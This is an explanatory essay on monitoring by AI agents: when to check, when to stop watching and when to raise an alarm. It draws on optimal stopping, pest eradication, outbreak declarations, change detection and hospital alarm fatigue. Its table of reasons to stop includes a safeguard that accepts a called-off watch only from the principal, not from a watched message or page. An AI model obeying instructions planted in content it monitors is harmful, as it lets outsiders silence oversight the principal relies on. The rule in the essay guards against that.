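Saving checks for later helped only when checks were very scarce. With 10 a week, Static used them all about a third of the way through and missed an average of 18 later chances to make a helpful check. Sequential beat an otherwise identical policy that did not look ahead by 1.4 to 1.8 points with 10 checks and by about one point with 21. With 31 or 42, the two policies were identical. Even a perfect plan made in hindsight gained only 0.7 points from better timing with 10 checks, so looking ahead may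 not explain all of Sequential's lead. When the researchers kept the limit at 21 and added 21 hidden events to the week, the possible gain from planning ahead rose from zero to 0.65 points. An agent therefore needs to ration its checks only when its limit is too low to cover all the useful ones, and can otherwise judge each check by itself.

BudgetPM learned from 4,332 possible checks in 20 simulated weeks of the same game. A company with two backup systems and one fault every few years has no comparable data, so it would do better to lengthen its square-root intervals until the checks fit the budget.

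## Deciding when to stop watching

An agent that checks at long intervals still finds a lasting fault eventually. Once it stops checking, it gets no new evidence, so it won't notice if stopping was a mistake. The principal then learns of the event only if another source reveals it.

Optimal stopping is the branch of mathematics that studies when to take a final step if waiting brings more information but has drawbacks. *Choosing optimal trigger points for ex situ, in toto conservation*, for example, uses it to decide when to move the only remaining population of a threatened species into captivity, which is irreversible. For an agent on watch, the final step is to stop checking.

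### Looking one check ahead

To find the best moment to stop, an agent would in principle have to compare stopping now with every possible plan for continuing. The one-step look-ahead rule requires only one comparison. The agent stops if stopping now is at least as good as checking once more and then stopping.

If one more check is worth making, the agent is clearly right to continue. The reverse doesn't always hold, because several more checks may be worth making even when the next one alone is not. In the early 1960s, the mathematicians Yuan-Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins described a class of problems, called the monotone case, in which the rule gives the best possible result. In these problems, once the next check isn't worth making, no later check will be either, whatever the agent sees in the meantime. If every further check would lose money, no series of them can make a profit. (For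 a watch with no fixed end, the proof needs some further conditions, which hold if the possible losses are bounded and every check has the same positive cost.)

Looking only one check ahead doesn't work for the eight-hour computation, because it is not a monotone case. Two hours in, the next check can't find a result, so the agent would give up, even though a check at eight hours would be well worth making. When the chance of finding something will rise, the agent should compare stopping with the best later check.

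### A target that may not be there

Suppose an agent is searching a company's old files for a leaked password. There is a 50% chance that the files contain one, and finding it would avoid a loss of $1,000. Each search costs $5 and, if the password is there, has an independent 30% chance of finding it.

If p is the current probability that there is a password, the next search is worth p × 0.3 × $1,000, or $300p. That is more than the search's $5 cost as long as p is above 5/300, or about 1.7%.

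To see how fast p falls, it is easiest to use odds, the probability that the password is there divided by the probability that it isn't. The odds start at 1. An empty search is certain if there is no password and has a 70% chance if there is one, so each empty search multiplies the odds by 0.7. After n of them the odds are 0.7^n, and

p = 0.7^n / (1 + 0.7^n).

A probability of 1 in 60 corresponds to odds of 1 to 59, so the agent should stop at the first n for which 0.7^n is at most 1/59. This requires n to be at least ln 59 / ln(1/0.7) = 4.078/0.357, or about 11.4, so the agent stops after 12 empty searches.

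| Empty searches so far | Probability of a password | Value of the next search | Value minus the $5 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | $150.00 | $145.00 |
| 1 | 41.2% | $123.53 | $118.53 |
| 4 | 19.4% | $58.08 | $53.08 |
| 8 | 5.5% | $16.35 | $11.35 |
| 11 | 1.9% | $5.82 | $0.82 |
| 12 | 1.4% | $4.10 | −$0.90 |

Each empty search lowers p and a successful one ends the watch, so this is a monotone case and no other plan can do better on average. Searching up to 12 times gives an expected net gain of about $455, compared with about $397 for a limit of five searches and $441 for a limit of 20. A limit of 11 or 13 would reduce the expected gain by less than 50 cents.

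Higher stakes call for relatively few extra searches, because each search cuts the odds by the same factor. If the password could cause $100,000 of damage instead of $1,000, the agent should stop after 25 searches. The detection probability matters a great deal. For the $1,000 password, the agent should make 28 searches if each has a 10% chance of detection instead of 30%, and only six if the chance is 60%.

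When the agent stops after 12 searches, there is still a 1.4% chance that the password is there. Its report should give that figure, because finding that no further search is worth $5 doesn't show that there is no password.

### When the event could still happen tomorrow

If the backup agent is certain that the hazard rate is 1 in 1,000 per day, silence is no reason to stop, because the risk is the same every day. Checking at the best interval saves the company about $58.60 a day, on day 5,000 as well as day 1. The agent should keep checking until something else changes, such as the price of a test or the value of the data.

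In practice the agent doesn't know the hazard rate, so a long silence does lower its estimate. With the gamma-Poisson update, starting from the equivalent of one fault in 1,000 days, the estimated rate after t quiet days is 1/(1,000 + t). Putting this into the square-root rule gives a best interval of

T = √((1,000 + t)/2,000) days.

T is 17 hours at the start and 24 hours after 1,000 quiet days. The watch stops being worthwhile when T reaches the backstop delay of 30 days, which happens when (1,000 + t)/2,000 = 900. The agent would need about 1.8 million quiet days, or nearly 5,000 years, to reach that point. Even if it had given its starting estimate only a tenth of the weight, it would need nearly 500 years.

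These figures are absurd because a test costs so little compared with the loss it prevents. If each test cost $500 in engineer's time, the best interval between tests would start at about 22 days and reach 30 after 800 quiet days. Silence alone would then be a good reason to stop after a little over two years.

A long stretch without a fault is also stronger evidence for stopping if the event may have become impossible. Suppose the backup provider releases a fix that has a 50% chance of removing the fault for good. If the fix didn't work, the hazard rate is still 1 in 1,000. The odds that the fix failed fall by almost two-thirds with every 1,000 quiet days, and a 50-cent test stops being worthwhile after about 7,500 days, or 20 years. That is 240 times shorter than when the agent was only unsure of the rate. Even so, most watches for a lasting fault will end for some other reason long before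 the lack of faults justifies stopping.

### Awaited events and deadlines

When an agent is waiting for an event, silence can become a reason to stop once the due date has passed. In the parcel example, 10 of the 30 parcels outstanding after nine days would eventually arrive. If eight of those 10 arrived by day 14, 22 would remain outstanding, 20 of them lost, and the chance that a given parcel was still on its way would have fallen to 9%. The agent can then reasonably stop looking for a delivery, but it should first tell the principal, who may be able to claim a refund.

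A deadline can make it right to stop watching even when the event is no less likely than before. Suppose the backup company will retire its database on Friday evening and won't need the copies after that. Finding a fault six hours before then would save at most a quarter of a day's exposure, or $500. If the previous test was a day earlier, the chance of a new fault is 1 in 1,000, so a test at that point is worth exactly the 50 cents it costs. Any later test would be worth less than it costs, even though the backups are just as likely to fail.

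### When to stop looking for a weed

People who try to eradicate invasive species have to decide when a plant or animal they no longer see is really gone. Many wait a fixed time. *Invasive species eradication* (Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley, 2023) reports that two years without a sighting is a popular rule for animals and that three to five years is common for weeds. Such rules don't account for how thoroughly anyone looked or what a mistake would cost.

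A better-founded approach is to calculate the probability that the species is absent, using the same update as for the intruder, and stop when that probability passes a threshold such as 95%. Ramsey and colleagues give an example in which managers are already 90% sure that their poison or traps have worked. To become 95% sure, they need to find nothing in a search that had a 53% chance of detecting any survivors, and to become 99% sure, that chance must be 91%.

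The threshold is arbitrary, however. In the search for the password, a 95% threshold would stop the agent after nine searches and a 99% threshold after 13, whether the password could do $1,000 of damage or $100,000. Errors also accumulate over several searches. If managers declare ten zones clear, each with 95% confidence, there is a 40% chance that at least one still has survivors. Ramsey and colleagues therefore recommend continuing cheap surveillance, such as reports from the public, in zones already declared clear. Any survivors are likely to multiply and become easier to find.

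In *Optimal eradication*, Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006) replaced the threshold with a cost calculation. They looked for the number of empty yearly surveys that minimises the cost of surveying plus the expected cost of stopping too soon and letting the weed escape. A weed can hide as seeds in the soil or die out, so their model includes both the chance that a survey detects it and the chance that it persists from year to year.

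A simplified version shows how the trade-off works. Let r be the chance that the weed survives a year and also escapes that year's survey. After n surveys, the chance that it has survived and escaped them all is r^n. If each survey costs C and an escape costs E, a plan to stop after n empty surveys has an expected cost of

nC + r^n E,

leaving aside the cost of treating any weeds the surveys find. Treating n as continuous and setting the derivative to zero gives r^n = C/(E ln(1/r)). For example, if the weed has an 80% chance of surviving each year and a 50% chance of escaping a survey, r is 0.4. With surveys at $1,000 and an escape at $50,000, the formula gives 4.2 years. Four surveys bring the expected cost to $5,280, compared with $6,200 for three and $5,512 for five.

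Regan and colleagues calculated exactly when to stop using stochastic dynamic programming, which works backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. They found that a rule of thumb came close to the exact answer. They applied their approach to a bitterweed eradication programme and judged that its actual stopping time had been cautious.

How long to keep checking depends on the model used to estimate whether there is still something to find. Rout and McCarthy (2008), in *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species*, compared two methods for deciding when to stop surveying for bitterweed. Regan's method required three years of empty surveys, while theirs required 11. Both methods used the same data and weighed the cost of surveys against the cost of stopping too soon. They differed in how they estimated the probability that the weed was still there. Rout and McCarthy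 used the pattern of past sightings instead of detection and persistence rates. A fuller paper with the same title, by Rout, Salomon and McCarthy (2009), explains that this estimate assumes a constant sighting rate. Assuming a declining rate generally led to an even longer wait.

A stopping time can therefore be much more sensitive to the choice of model than a checking interval. Rout, Thompson and McCarthy (2009), in *Robust decisions for declaring eradication of invasive species*, looked for a decision that would remain acceptable if the estimated probability was wrong. They used info-gap theory, which sets a minimum standard for the outcome and finds the decision that still meets it under the largest error. They advise making at least as many surveys as would minimise expected cost.

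In the password search, uncertainty about how well the searches work is a reason to add checks. Suppose the searches all have either a 10% or a 50% chance of finding the password if it is there, and the agent considers the two equally likely. The average is still 30%, but each empty search is also evidence that the searches are poor. After 12 empty searches, the chance that the password is there is about 12% instead of 1.4%, and the agent should continue until it has made 22.

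### Tasmanian devils and costs that are hard to price

The harm from stopping too soon is often the hardest thing to estimate, as managers found on the Forestier Peninsula in Tasmania. They wanted to create a healthy population of Tasmanian devils there, safe from a contagious facial cancer that had cut wild numbers by 80%, but first they had to remove the existing, partly infected population. In 2012 they caught 35 devils, all in the first 12 of 27 days of trapping. In May 2015, when the peninsula was apparently clear, they heard that a landholder might have released a devil from an infected area. They gave the report a 40% chance of being true and put out cameras for 36 days.

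In *Monitoring, imperfect detection, and risk optimization of a Tasmanian devil insurance population*, Rout, Baker and colleagues used Regan's approach to work out whether the managers should then monitor for another 14 days. The cheaper way to monitor cost 6,000 Australian dollars. Releasing healthy devils too soon would mean repeating the removal and the release, at an estimated cost of $676,470. The extra monitoring would therefore have to lower the chance of a remaining devil by about 0.9 percentage points to pay for itself. By the model's estimate, the chance was already less than that, so the extra monitoring could not pay for itself.

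The managers monitored for a second period anyway and released 39 healthy devils in November 2015. Rout and colleagues call this prudent. Their estimate left out the suffering of newly infected devils and the damage to the programme's reputation and funding. More monitoring would have been worthwhile if a premature release cost more than $1.8 million, or $1.35 million if devils often wandered in from outside. The model also assumed that the cameras could detect every devil given enough time, which might not be true of a devil that avoids cameras.

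A principal may feel the same unease when an agent recommends stopping. The agent can help by calculating, as Rout and colleagues did, how large the loss would have to be to justify another check. If another search is justified only for losses above $20,000, the principal may know at once whether a missed password could do that much harm.

### Protecting something that may already be gone

Sometimes the agent or the principal can act without knowing whether there is anything left to protect. In *When to stop managing or surveying cryptic threatened species*, Chadès, McDonald-Madden and colleagues (2008) asked how long to keep protecting a rare animal that nobody has seen. Under the best plan, managers first protect the site without checking whether the animal is there. After enough years without a sighting, they switch to searching for it, and if they don't find it, they give up and spend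 the money elsewhere.

*A primer on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs)* (Chadès, Pascal and colleagues, 2021) uses a population of Sumatran tigers as its main example. A POMDP is a model for making a series of decisions when one can't see the true state of things directly. The tigers have a 10% chance of dying out each year without protection, and about 6% with it. Staff protecting the site have only a 1% chance a year of seeing a tiger that is there, while a dedicated survey has a 78% chance.

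With these figures, there would still be a 50% chance that tigers were present after 11 years of protection without a sighting. A year-long survey that found none would then lower that chance to about 15%, and a second would lower it to about 3%. Eleven years of patrols without a sighting are weaker evidence than two years of surveys that find nothing, so the plan includes a survey before the managers give up. Similarly, an agent that has only glanced at a dashboard for months should make one thorough check before it ends the watch.

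In a University of Queensland (2008) statement about the research, Chadès said that managers who can't find a threatened species after seven or more years should probably give up on that site. McDonald-Madden added that managers should often protect a site for much longer than the team had expected. How long to search or protect depends on how valuable the species is, how fast it may die out and how easy it is to find, so seven years is not a general limit. *Optimal allocation of conservation resources to species that may be extinct* covers the same trade-off between giving up too soon and wasting money on a species that no longer exists, with examples from the dodo to the mountain pygmy-possum.

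Assuming an animal is absent because no one has seen it can lead to much worse decisions. McDonald-Madden, Chadès and colleagues (2011), in *Allocating conservation resources between areas where persistence of a species is uncertain*, modelled two tiger populations that share one budget. When the animals were very hard to see, plans that assumed managers always know whether tigers are present performed up to 90% worse than plans that allowed for unseen tigers. The two kinds of plan performed equally well only when staff were certain to see the animals while protecting them.

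### Declaring an outbreak over

The World Health Organization declares an Ebola outbreak over 42 days after the last possible exposure to a confirmed case. People usually fall ill within 21 days of infection, so the rule allows two full incubation periods. Governments have good reasons not to wait longer, because travel and trade restrictions may continue until the declaration.

The rule is safer when doctors detect a larger share of cases. Suppose the virus is still spreading and three people fall ill during the 42 days. If doctors have an 80% chance of detecting each case, independently of the others, the chance that they miss all three is 0.8%. If they have only a 40% chance, it is about 22%.

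The rule has failed in practice. Liberia completed its 42 days on 9 May 2015 and had new cases before the end of June. Some survivors carry the virus for months and can still pass it on. A waiting time based on the incubation period doesn't account for them. The World Health Organization therefore asks countries to maintain heightened surveillance for 90 days after the declaration. As in the zones already cleared of pests, some monitoring continues after the most intensive work ends.

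Polio is much harder to declare over, because only about 1 in 200 infections causes paralysis and most of the others go unnoticed. A chain of 138 infections has about an even chance of causing no paralysis (0.995^138 ≈ 0.5). The virus can therefore spread unseen for a long time, and a waiting time based only on the incubation period would be far too short. An agent whose checks catch only a small share of events should likewise wait far longer before it concludes that the events have stopped.

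### Good and bad reasons to stop

The following reasons justify ending a watch, provided that the agent has the authority to do so.

| Reason to stop | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The event has happened | The agent can point to the evidence, and its report has reached the principal |
| The event no longer matters | Nobody would act differently if the next check found it |
| The target is probably absent | No available check is worth its cost, even at the lowest plausible detection probability |
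| The event is too rare to watch for | The best interval is longer than the backstop delay |
| Another watcher has taken over | A deliberate test event reaches the principal through the new watcher |
| The principal has called off the watch | The instruction came from the principal, not from a message or page the agent was watching |

A long run of empty checks justifies stopping only if that run would be unlikely when there is still something to watch for. The chance is about 90% for 100 quiet days of backups, but only 1.4% for 12 empty searches for a password that is there.

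Having looked everywhere once is a good reason to stop only if the event can't happen later. It would not have justified the agent that gave up waiting for Diana Miller's message, because the message could still have arrived. If the event can still happen, the agent needs to show that waiting is no longer worthwhile.

An agent also shouldn't stop just because the next check would come too early to find anything. It should work out when a check would first be worth making and sleep until then. It should ignore money already spent and decide by asking whether it would start the watch today, knowing what it now knows.

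A check that failed to run can look like one that found nothing. If a test restore times out every day for a week, the agent can't count that as a week without backup problems. Before it stops watching, it should look up when a check last ran to completion and whether that check could have detected the event it is watching for.

A nearly full context window is a reason to start a fresh session with a short record of the watch. The agent is justified in ending the watch only if it would also have ended it with the same evidence and an empty context.

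## Deciding when to raise the alarm

An agent that keeps watching also has to decide what to do when a check seems to find something. It can tell someone straight away, look again or ignore it. The choice depends on how likely the finding is to be real, and when the event is rare, that likelihood is often much lower than it seems.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose that 1 check in 10,000 coincides with an event, and that a check raises an alarm 99% of the time when there is an event and 1% of the time when there isn't. In a million checks, 100 coincide with an event and 99 of those raise an alarm. The other 999,900 checks raise 9,999 false alarms. So 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100. People who overlook how rare events are tend to guess a far higher figure, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

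In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) used these numbers for a medical test and then applied the same reasoning to software that looks for intruders. The example is a small site that each day produces a million log records and has two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Intrusions therefore account for 2 records in 100,000. Even if the software flagged all of these and wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 of the rest, a third of its alarms would be false.

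Missing some intrusions only slightly changes the share of alarms that are real. If the software caught only 70% of the intrusion records, 58% of its alarms would be real instead of 67%. But if it wrongly flagged 1 harmless record in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for such software is how well it avoids false alarms. The paper acknowledges that its base rate is a guess, but the arithmetic is similar for any rare event.

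When the base rate is low, software can also be highly accurate without ever raising an alarm. In Axelsson's example, such software would classify 99.998% of the records correctly.

In the backup example, 1 in 100 tests of sound backups fails for an unrelated reason. Daily testing produces about ten false failures for every real one, so a failed test has about a 1-in-11 chance of being real. If the agent tested every hour and the false failures were independent, there would be about 240 for every real one, so checking more often makes each alarm less reliable. Beznosov's course slides, *Intrusion Detection* (2012), quote Axelsson's advice to compare false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, because a false-alarm rate per check can look tiny and still be far too high.

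Current AI agents can have much higher false alarm rates than 1%. In the tests by Maldaner and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with the sleep tool reported an event in 6 of the 20 runs that had none. If it caught every event but kept that false alarm rate on a watch where 1 run in 1,000 contained an event, about 1 report in 300 would be real. With wait_for, it made a false report in only 1 of 20 runs, so about 1 report in 50 would be real. Twenty runs are too few for a precise rate, but even a much better agent would have trouble with events this rare.

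### Setting the threshold from the costs

An unreliable alarm can still be worth raising. Let p be the probability that the event has happened, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the extra loss if the event has happened and the agent stays silent. Raising the alarm costs (1 − p)F on average and staying silent costs pM. The agent should therefore raise the alarm when

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for raising the alarm is a 1% chance of a real problem. An alarm with a 49 in 50 chance of being false would then be justified.

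The cost of staying silent about a real fault depends on how soon the agent could get better evidence. At the backup company, a false alarm costs $100 of an engineer's time. If the next test is tomorrow, staying silent about a real fault until then costs another $2,000, so the agent should call the engineer if the probability of a fault is above 100/2,100, or about 5%. After one failed test the probability is 9%, so calling is better than waiting.

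But if the agent can repeat the test within an hour, waiting costs only $83 when there is a fault. The agent should then call at once only if the probability of a fault is above 100/183, or about 55%. One failed test leaves the probability below that, so the agent should repeat the test first. The repeat costs 50 cents plus an average of about $7.60 for the delay, and it saves about $90 by ruling out most false alarms. If the second test also fails, the probability of a fault rises to 91%, so the agent should call. If an hour with broken backups cost $5,000, the threshold would be 2%, and the agent should call after the first failure.

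The 91% holds only if the two tests fail for independent reasons. If the first failed because the test server had run out of disk space, a second test on the same server would fail too. The agent should run the second test on a different machine.

### Detecting a change in noisy data

A failed restore is a fairly clear signal, but often an agent sees only noisy measurements, such as the number of failed logins per hour, and has to notice when their usual pattern changes. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) reviews the mathematics of detecting such a change with as little delay as possible for a given level of false alarms.

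Suppose the backups are on an old disk that has a 1% chance of starting to fail each night. A quick test gives a warning on 10% of nights while the disk is sound and on 50% once it has started to fail. An agent that raised the alarm at every warning would raise a false alarm about once every ten nights while the disk was sound, so it should combine the results of several nights instead.

The agent needs the likelihood ratio L, which is the probability of a result after the change divided by its probability before. The ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a warning and 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for a night without one.

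The statistician E. S. Page's method, the cumulative sum or CuSum, adds up the logarithms of these ratios and never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + ln L).

The agent keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero. A warning adds 1.61 and a night without one subtracts 0.59. The total tends to drift down towards zero while the disk is sound and to climb after the disk starts to fail, and the agent raises the alarm when it reaches a threshold b. If the total could go below zero, a long period with a sound disk would make it very negative, and later warnings would first have to cancel that. The average time to a false alarm is at least e^b nights, so a threshold of 4.61 gives an average of at least 100 nights.

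Albert Shiryaev's method instead tracks the probability p that the change has already happened. If ρ is the chance of a change each night, the agent takes three steps:

1. It allows for a change since the last result, by replacing p with q = p + (1 − p)ρ.
2. It updates on the new result, which gives a probability of qL / (qL + 1 − q).
3. It raises the alarm if this probability has reached a threshold A.

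The table follows both methods for eight nights, starting with a disk that the agent knows to be sound.

| Night | Result | Page's total | Shiryaev's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No warning | 0 | 0.6% |
| 2 | Warning | 1.61 | 7.3% |
| 3 | No warning | 1.02 | 4.7% |
| 4 | No warning | 0.43 | 3.2% |
| 5 | Warning | 2.04 | 18.0% |
| 6 | Warning | 3.65 | 53.8% |
| 7 | No warning | 3.06 | 39.7% |
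| 8 | Warning | 4.67 | 77.1% |

On night 5, for example, the probability first rises from 3.2% to 4.2% because the disk has had another night to fail. The warning then raises it to 18%. With thresholds of 4.61 for Page's total and 75% for Shiryaev's probability, both methods raise the alarm on night 8. If the assumed rates are right, at most a quarter of the alarms raised at the 75% threshold are false.

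The cost formula from the previous section gives an upper limit for A if M is the loss from waiting one more night. Above that limit, the agent should raise the alarm even if the next test would settle the matter. The best threshold can be lower because the next test usually won't settle it.

Page designed the cumulative sum to be practical, and others later proved that it gives the shortest worst-case delay for a given false alarm rate. Shiryaev's rule gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm, but unlike Page's, it requires an estimate of the hazard rate.

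With either method, reducing false alarms lengthens the delay, but only moderately. In simulations of Shiryaev's rule that Veeravalli and Banerjee report, the average delay was 8.9 observations when 5.9% of alarms were false, 13.9 when 0.56% were, and 18.6 when 0.056% were. Each tenfold cut in false alarms added about five observations. For the disk, the same cut would add about four and a half nights.

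Both methods also assume that the agent knows how the measurements behave before and after the change. When changes are rare, the agent usually has plenty of time to learn what is normal, but it is harder to know in advance what a failing disk or an attack looks like. The agent can compare the data with a range of possible changes and use whichever fits best, but this generally means keeping old measurements as well as a running total.

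### Observing only when the risk is high enough

So far the agent has tested the disk every night. If each test has a cost, it can save money by skipping some of them. Dalang and Shiryaev (2015), in *A Quickest Detection Problem with an Observation Cost*, set the cost of a false alarm to 1 and looked for the policy that minimises

P(false alarm) + a × (average delay) + b × (average time spent observing).

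The best policy depends on b, the penalty for observing. If b is zero, the watcher should observe all the time and use Shiryaev's original rule. If b is very high, the watcher should never observe and raise the alarm once enough time has passed. For the disk, with a threshold of 75%, this would mean replacing it after 138 nights without testing it.

Between these extremes, the best policy has two thresholds. The watcher doesn't observe while the probability of a change is below the lower threshold. It observes while the probability is between the two, and raises the alarm when it reaches the upper one.

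Suppose the agent uses thresholds of 5% and 75% for the disk. It starts with a sound disk and skips the first six nights, while the probability that the disk is failing climbs to 5.9%. It tests on the seventh night and gets no warning, which lowers the probability to 3.9%. It then skips two nights, the probability climbs back to 5.8%, and it tests again on the tenth. As long as there are no warnings, it tests every third night. A warning on the seventh night would have raised the probability to 27%, and the agent would have kept testing every night until the probability fell below 5% or reached 75%.

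The probability that the disk is failing rises while the agent isn't looking, because a healthy disk can start to fail. Of 1,000 disks in the same position after the seventh night, about 39 are failing. By the next night, about 10 of the other 961 have started to fail, bringing the total to about 49. A skipped test provides no evidence to offset that increase.

The agent can wait longer before checking again if the last result was more reassuring. When a test restore never misses a fault, a clean result brings the probability of a fault back to zero, so the gap between tests is always the same. The square-root rule for clear signals amounts to testing the backups whenever that probability reaches about 0.07%.

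Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, studied a similar problem in which the aim is to limit only the observations made before the change. Their method was meant for battery-powered sensors that must last for months, for example at a seabird colony, and that can wake more expensive equipment when something changes. They simulated normally distributed measurements whose average shifted by one standard deviation, with hazard rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20 per step and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm. With a detection delay 10% longer than under constant observation, they could skip up to 70% of the observations before the change. The later review by Veeravalli and Banerjee is more cautious, reporting that more than half can be skipped with a delay within 10% of that under constant observation.

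Skipping the same number of observations at random gave clearly worse results, especially when changes were rare. A random schedule is as likely to skip a test just after a suspicious result as after a reassuring one.

A policy with two thresholds was not the best in every case Banerjee and Veeravalli tried. With a 70% chance of a change at each step, for instance, the best policy had three. But such high hazard rates are unrealistic for most watches, and at those rates the policy made almost no observations anyway. In *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (2012), they also developed a version based on Page's total, for a watcher that doesn't know the hazard rate.

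The practical advantage for an AI agent is that its principal can usually set the two thresholds separately, using the upper one to control false alarms and the lower one to control spending on checks. But these savings come from simulations with known distributions, so an agent that misjudges the hazard rate or the noise may save less or react more slowly.

### How people respond to frequent alarms

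The harm from a false alarm includes its effect on whoever receives it. Hospitals have studied this for years because intensive care monitors sound an alarm whenever a patient's measurement leaves a set range. Staff who hear too many alarms may become less responsive to them, which is called alarm fatigue.

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm at the 77 beds of five adult intensive care units in a San Francisco hospital. In 31 days, the monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

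Four nurse researchers then examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, using the recorded heart signals and blood pressure. They judged 88.8% to be false. Even among 168 alarms that correctly reported ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Drew and colleagues also describe a death that the US press reported in 2010. The monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and none of the staff on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

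In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital to measure how quickly they responded to alarms. The 210 hours of video covered 40 patients, half in intensive care and half on a general ward. An alarm counted as actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. Only 12.9% of alarms about a patient's condition were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on the ward.

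The researchers then took 647 potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room and grouped them by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient's equipment had given in the previous two hours. The table shows how many minutes nurses took to respond to half of the alarms in each group, and to three quarters of them.

| Recent non-actionable alarms | Intensive care, half | Intensive care, three quarters | Ward, half | Ward, three quarters |
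|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, responses became slower as the number of recent alarms rose. On the ward, the typical response was no slower for patients with the highest number of recent alarms, but a quarter of their alarms went unanswered for almost an hour. In a statistical model, responses in both places were significantly slower after 30 or more recent alarms. The difference between the groups with the middle and highest numbers of recent alarms was not significant.

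This doesn't prove that the earlier alarms caused the delays. The sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were. Some slow responses may also have been reasonable, for example if the nurse knew that a child kept dislodging a sensor. All the filming took place on weekdays during the day, and 4 of the 36 nurses said they had responded faster because of the cameras. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) summarises a later study by the same group, in which the mean response time was more than ten minutes and less than 1% of alarms were actionable.

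Laboratory experiments make it more plausible that unreliable alarms cause slower responses. Bonafide and colleagues cite experiments in which people quickly learned to ignore alarms, or respond to them more slowly, when many were false. In one, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied probability matching, which means responding to roughly the share of alarms one expects to be real. For example, someone who expects 30% of alarms to be real would respond to about 30% of them.

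Matching is a poor strategy when the alarms all look alike. If 30 of 100 alarms are real, someone who answers 30 at random will catch about 9 real events and miss 21. By the formula for weighing misses against needless responses, the person should answer all the alarms or none. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless response, every alarm with more than a 9% chance of being real is worth answering. Drew and colleagues found that 11% of heart-rhythm alarms were real, so answering all of them would still make sense, while a person who matched would answer about one in nine.

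Axelsson expected security staff to lose trust too. In the version of the paper that Beznosov reproduces, he writes that most operators will have completely lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. On many hospital monitors, far more than half the alarms are false, yet nurses still answer a good share of them, perhaps because a life may be at stake.

Researchers have not established how much alarm fatigue a given number of alarms causes, and they do not agree on how to measure it, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*. In a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* found no significant difference in reported fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. Either fatigue doesn't build up with days worked, or the survey was too small to show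 that it does.

These studies also concern nurses and bedside monitors, so applying them to messages from AI agents involves some guesswork. An engineer who gets one false alarm a month is in a very different position from a nurse who hears one every few minutes. But the possible cost of slower responses is easy to include in the threshold. If a false alarm made the backup company's engineer respond an hour later to the next real fault, the delay would cost another $83, nearly as much as the time wasted on the false alarm itself.

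### What reduces needless alarms

Many of the needless alarms in San Francisco had simple causes. Some monitors gave repeated alarms for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in patients who had it all the time. Others missed heartbeats that were faint in some of the electrical signals but clear in others. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors use all the available signals, report atrial fibrillation only when it starts or stops, and prompt staff to adjust the alarm limits for each patient. They based these recommendations on the alarms they saw and did not test the changes.

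They also recommend adjustable delays, so that a brief deviation doesn't trigger an alarm. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms from pulse and blood oxygen monitors in a newborn unit in Kenya, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. Waiting 30 seconds before sounding the alarm would have prevented most of them, but it would also have made every remaining alarm 30 seconds late. A short alarm isn't necessarily harmless, so a hospital would need to check what the short ones were before silencing them.

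Training people to handle alarms better seems to help less. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and to 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant finding the alarm's cause and either dealing with it or telling a doctor. After the training, nurses still silenced, ignored or delayed responding to more than half of alarms. Because the study only compared results before and after, something else may have caused the improvement.

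Computer security has the same problem. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that because so few users are hackers, a person flagged by even good software can be at least as likely to be a normal user as a hacker. Acting on every signal is therefore expensive, but ignoring them all makes the software useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. Waiting allows more evidence to arrive, as in Page's and Shiryaev's methods, but it also gives a real intruder more time.

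### Designing an agent's alerts

For the backup agent, a reasonable set of rules might look like this.

| What the agent finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The test restore succeeds | Records the time and result, and sends nothing |
| One test fails | Repeats the test on another machine within the hour |
| Both tests fail | Calls the engineer |
| Restores are slowly taking longer | Adds this to the next summary |
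| No test has finished for two days | Alerts the engineer that the watch is not working |

The agent should confirm a finding before raising the alarm when a second check is cheap and the delay would do little damage. Repeating a failed test before calling the engineer cuts the cost of false alarms from about $1 a day to about one and a half cents a day, including the price of the repeat tests. Confirmation is less useful for brief events, such as the ten-minute dip in a share price, because the second check may come after the event has ended and make a correct first reading look like a mistake.

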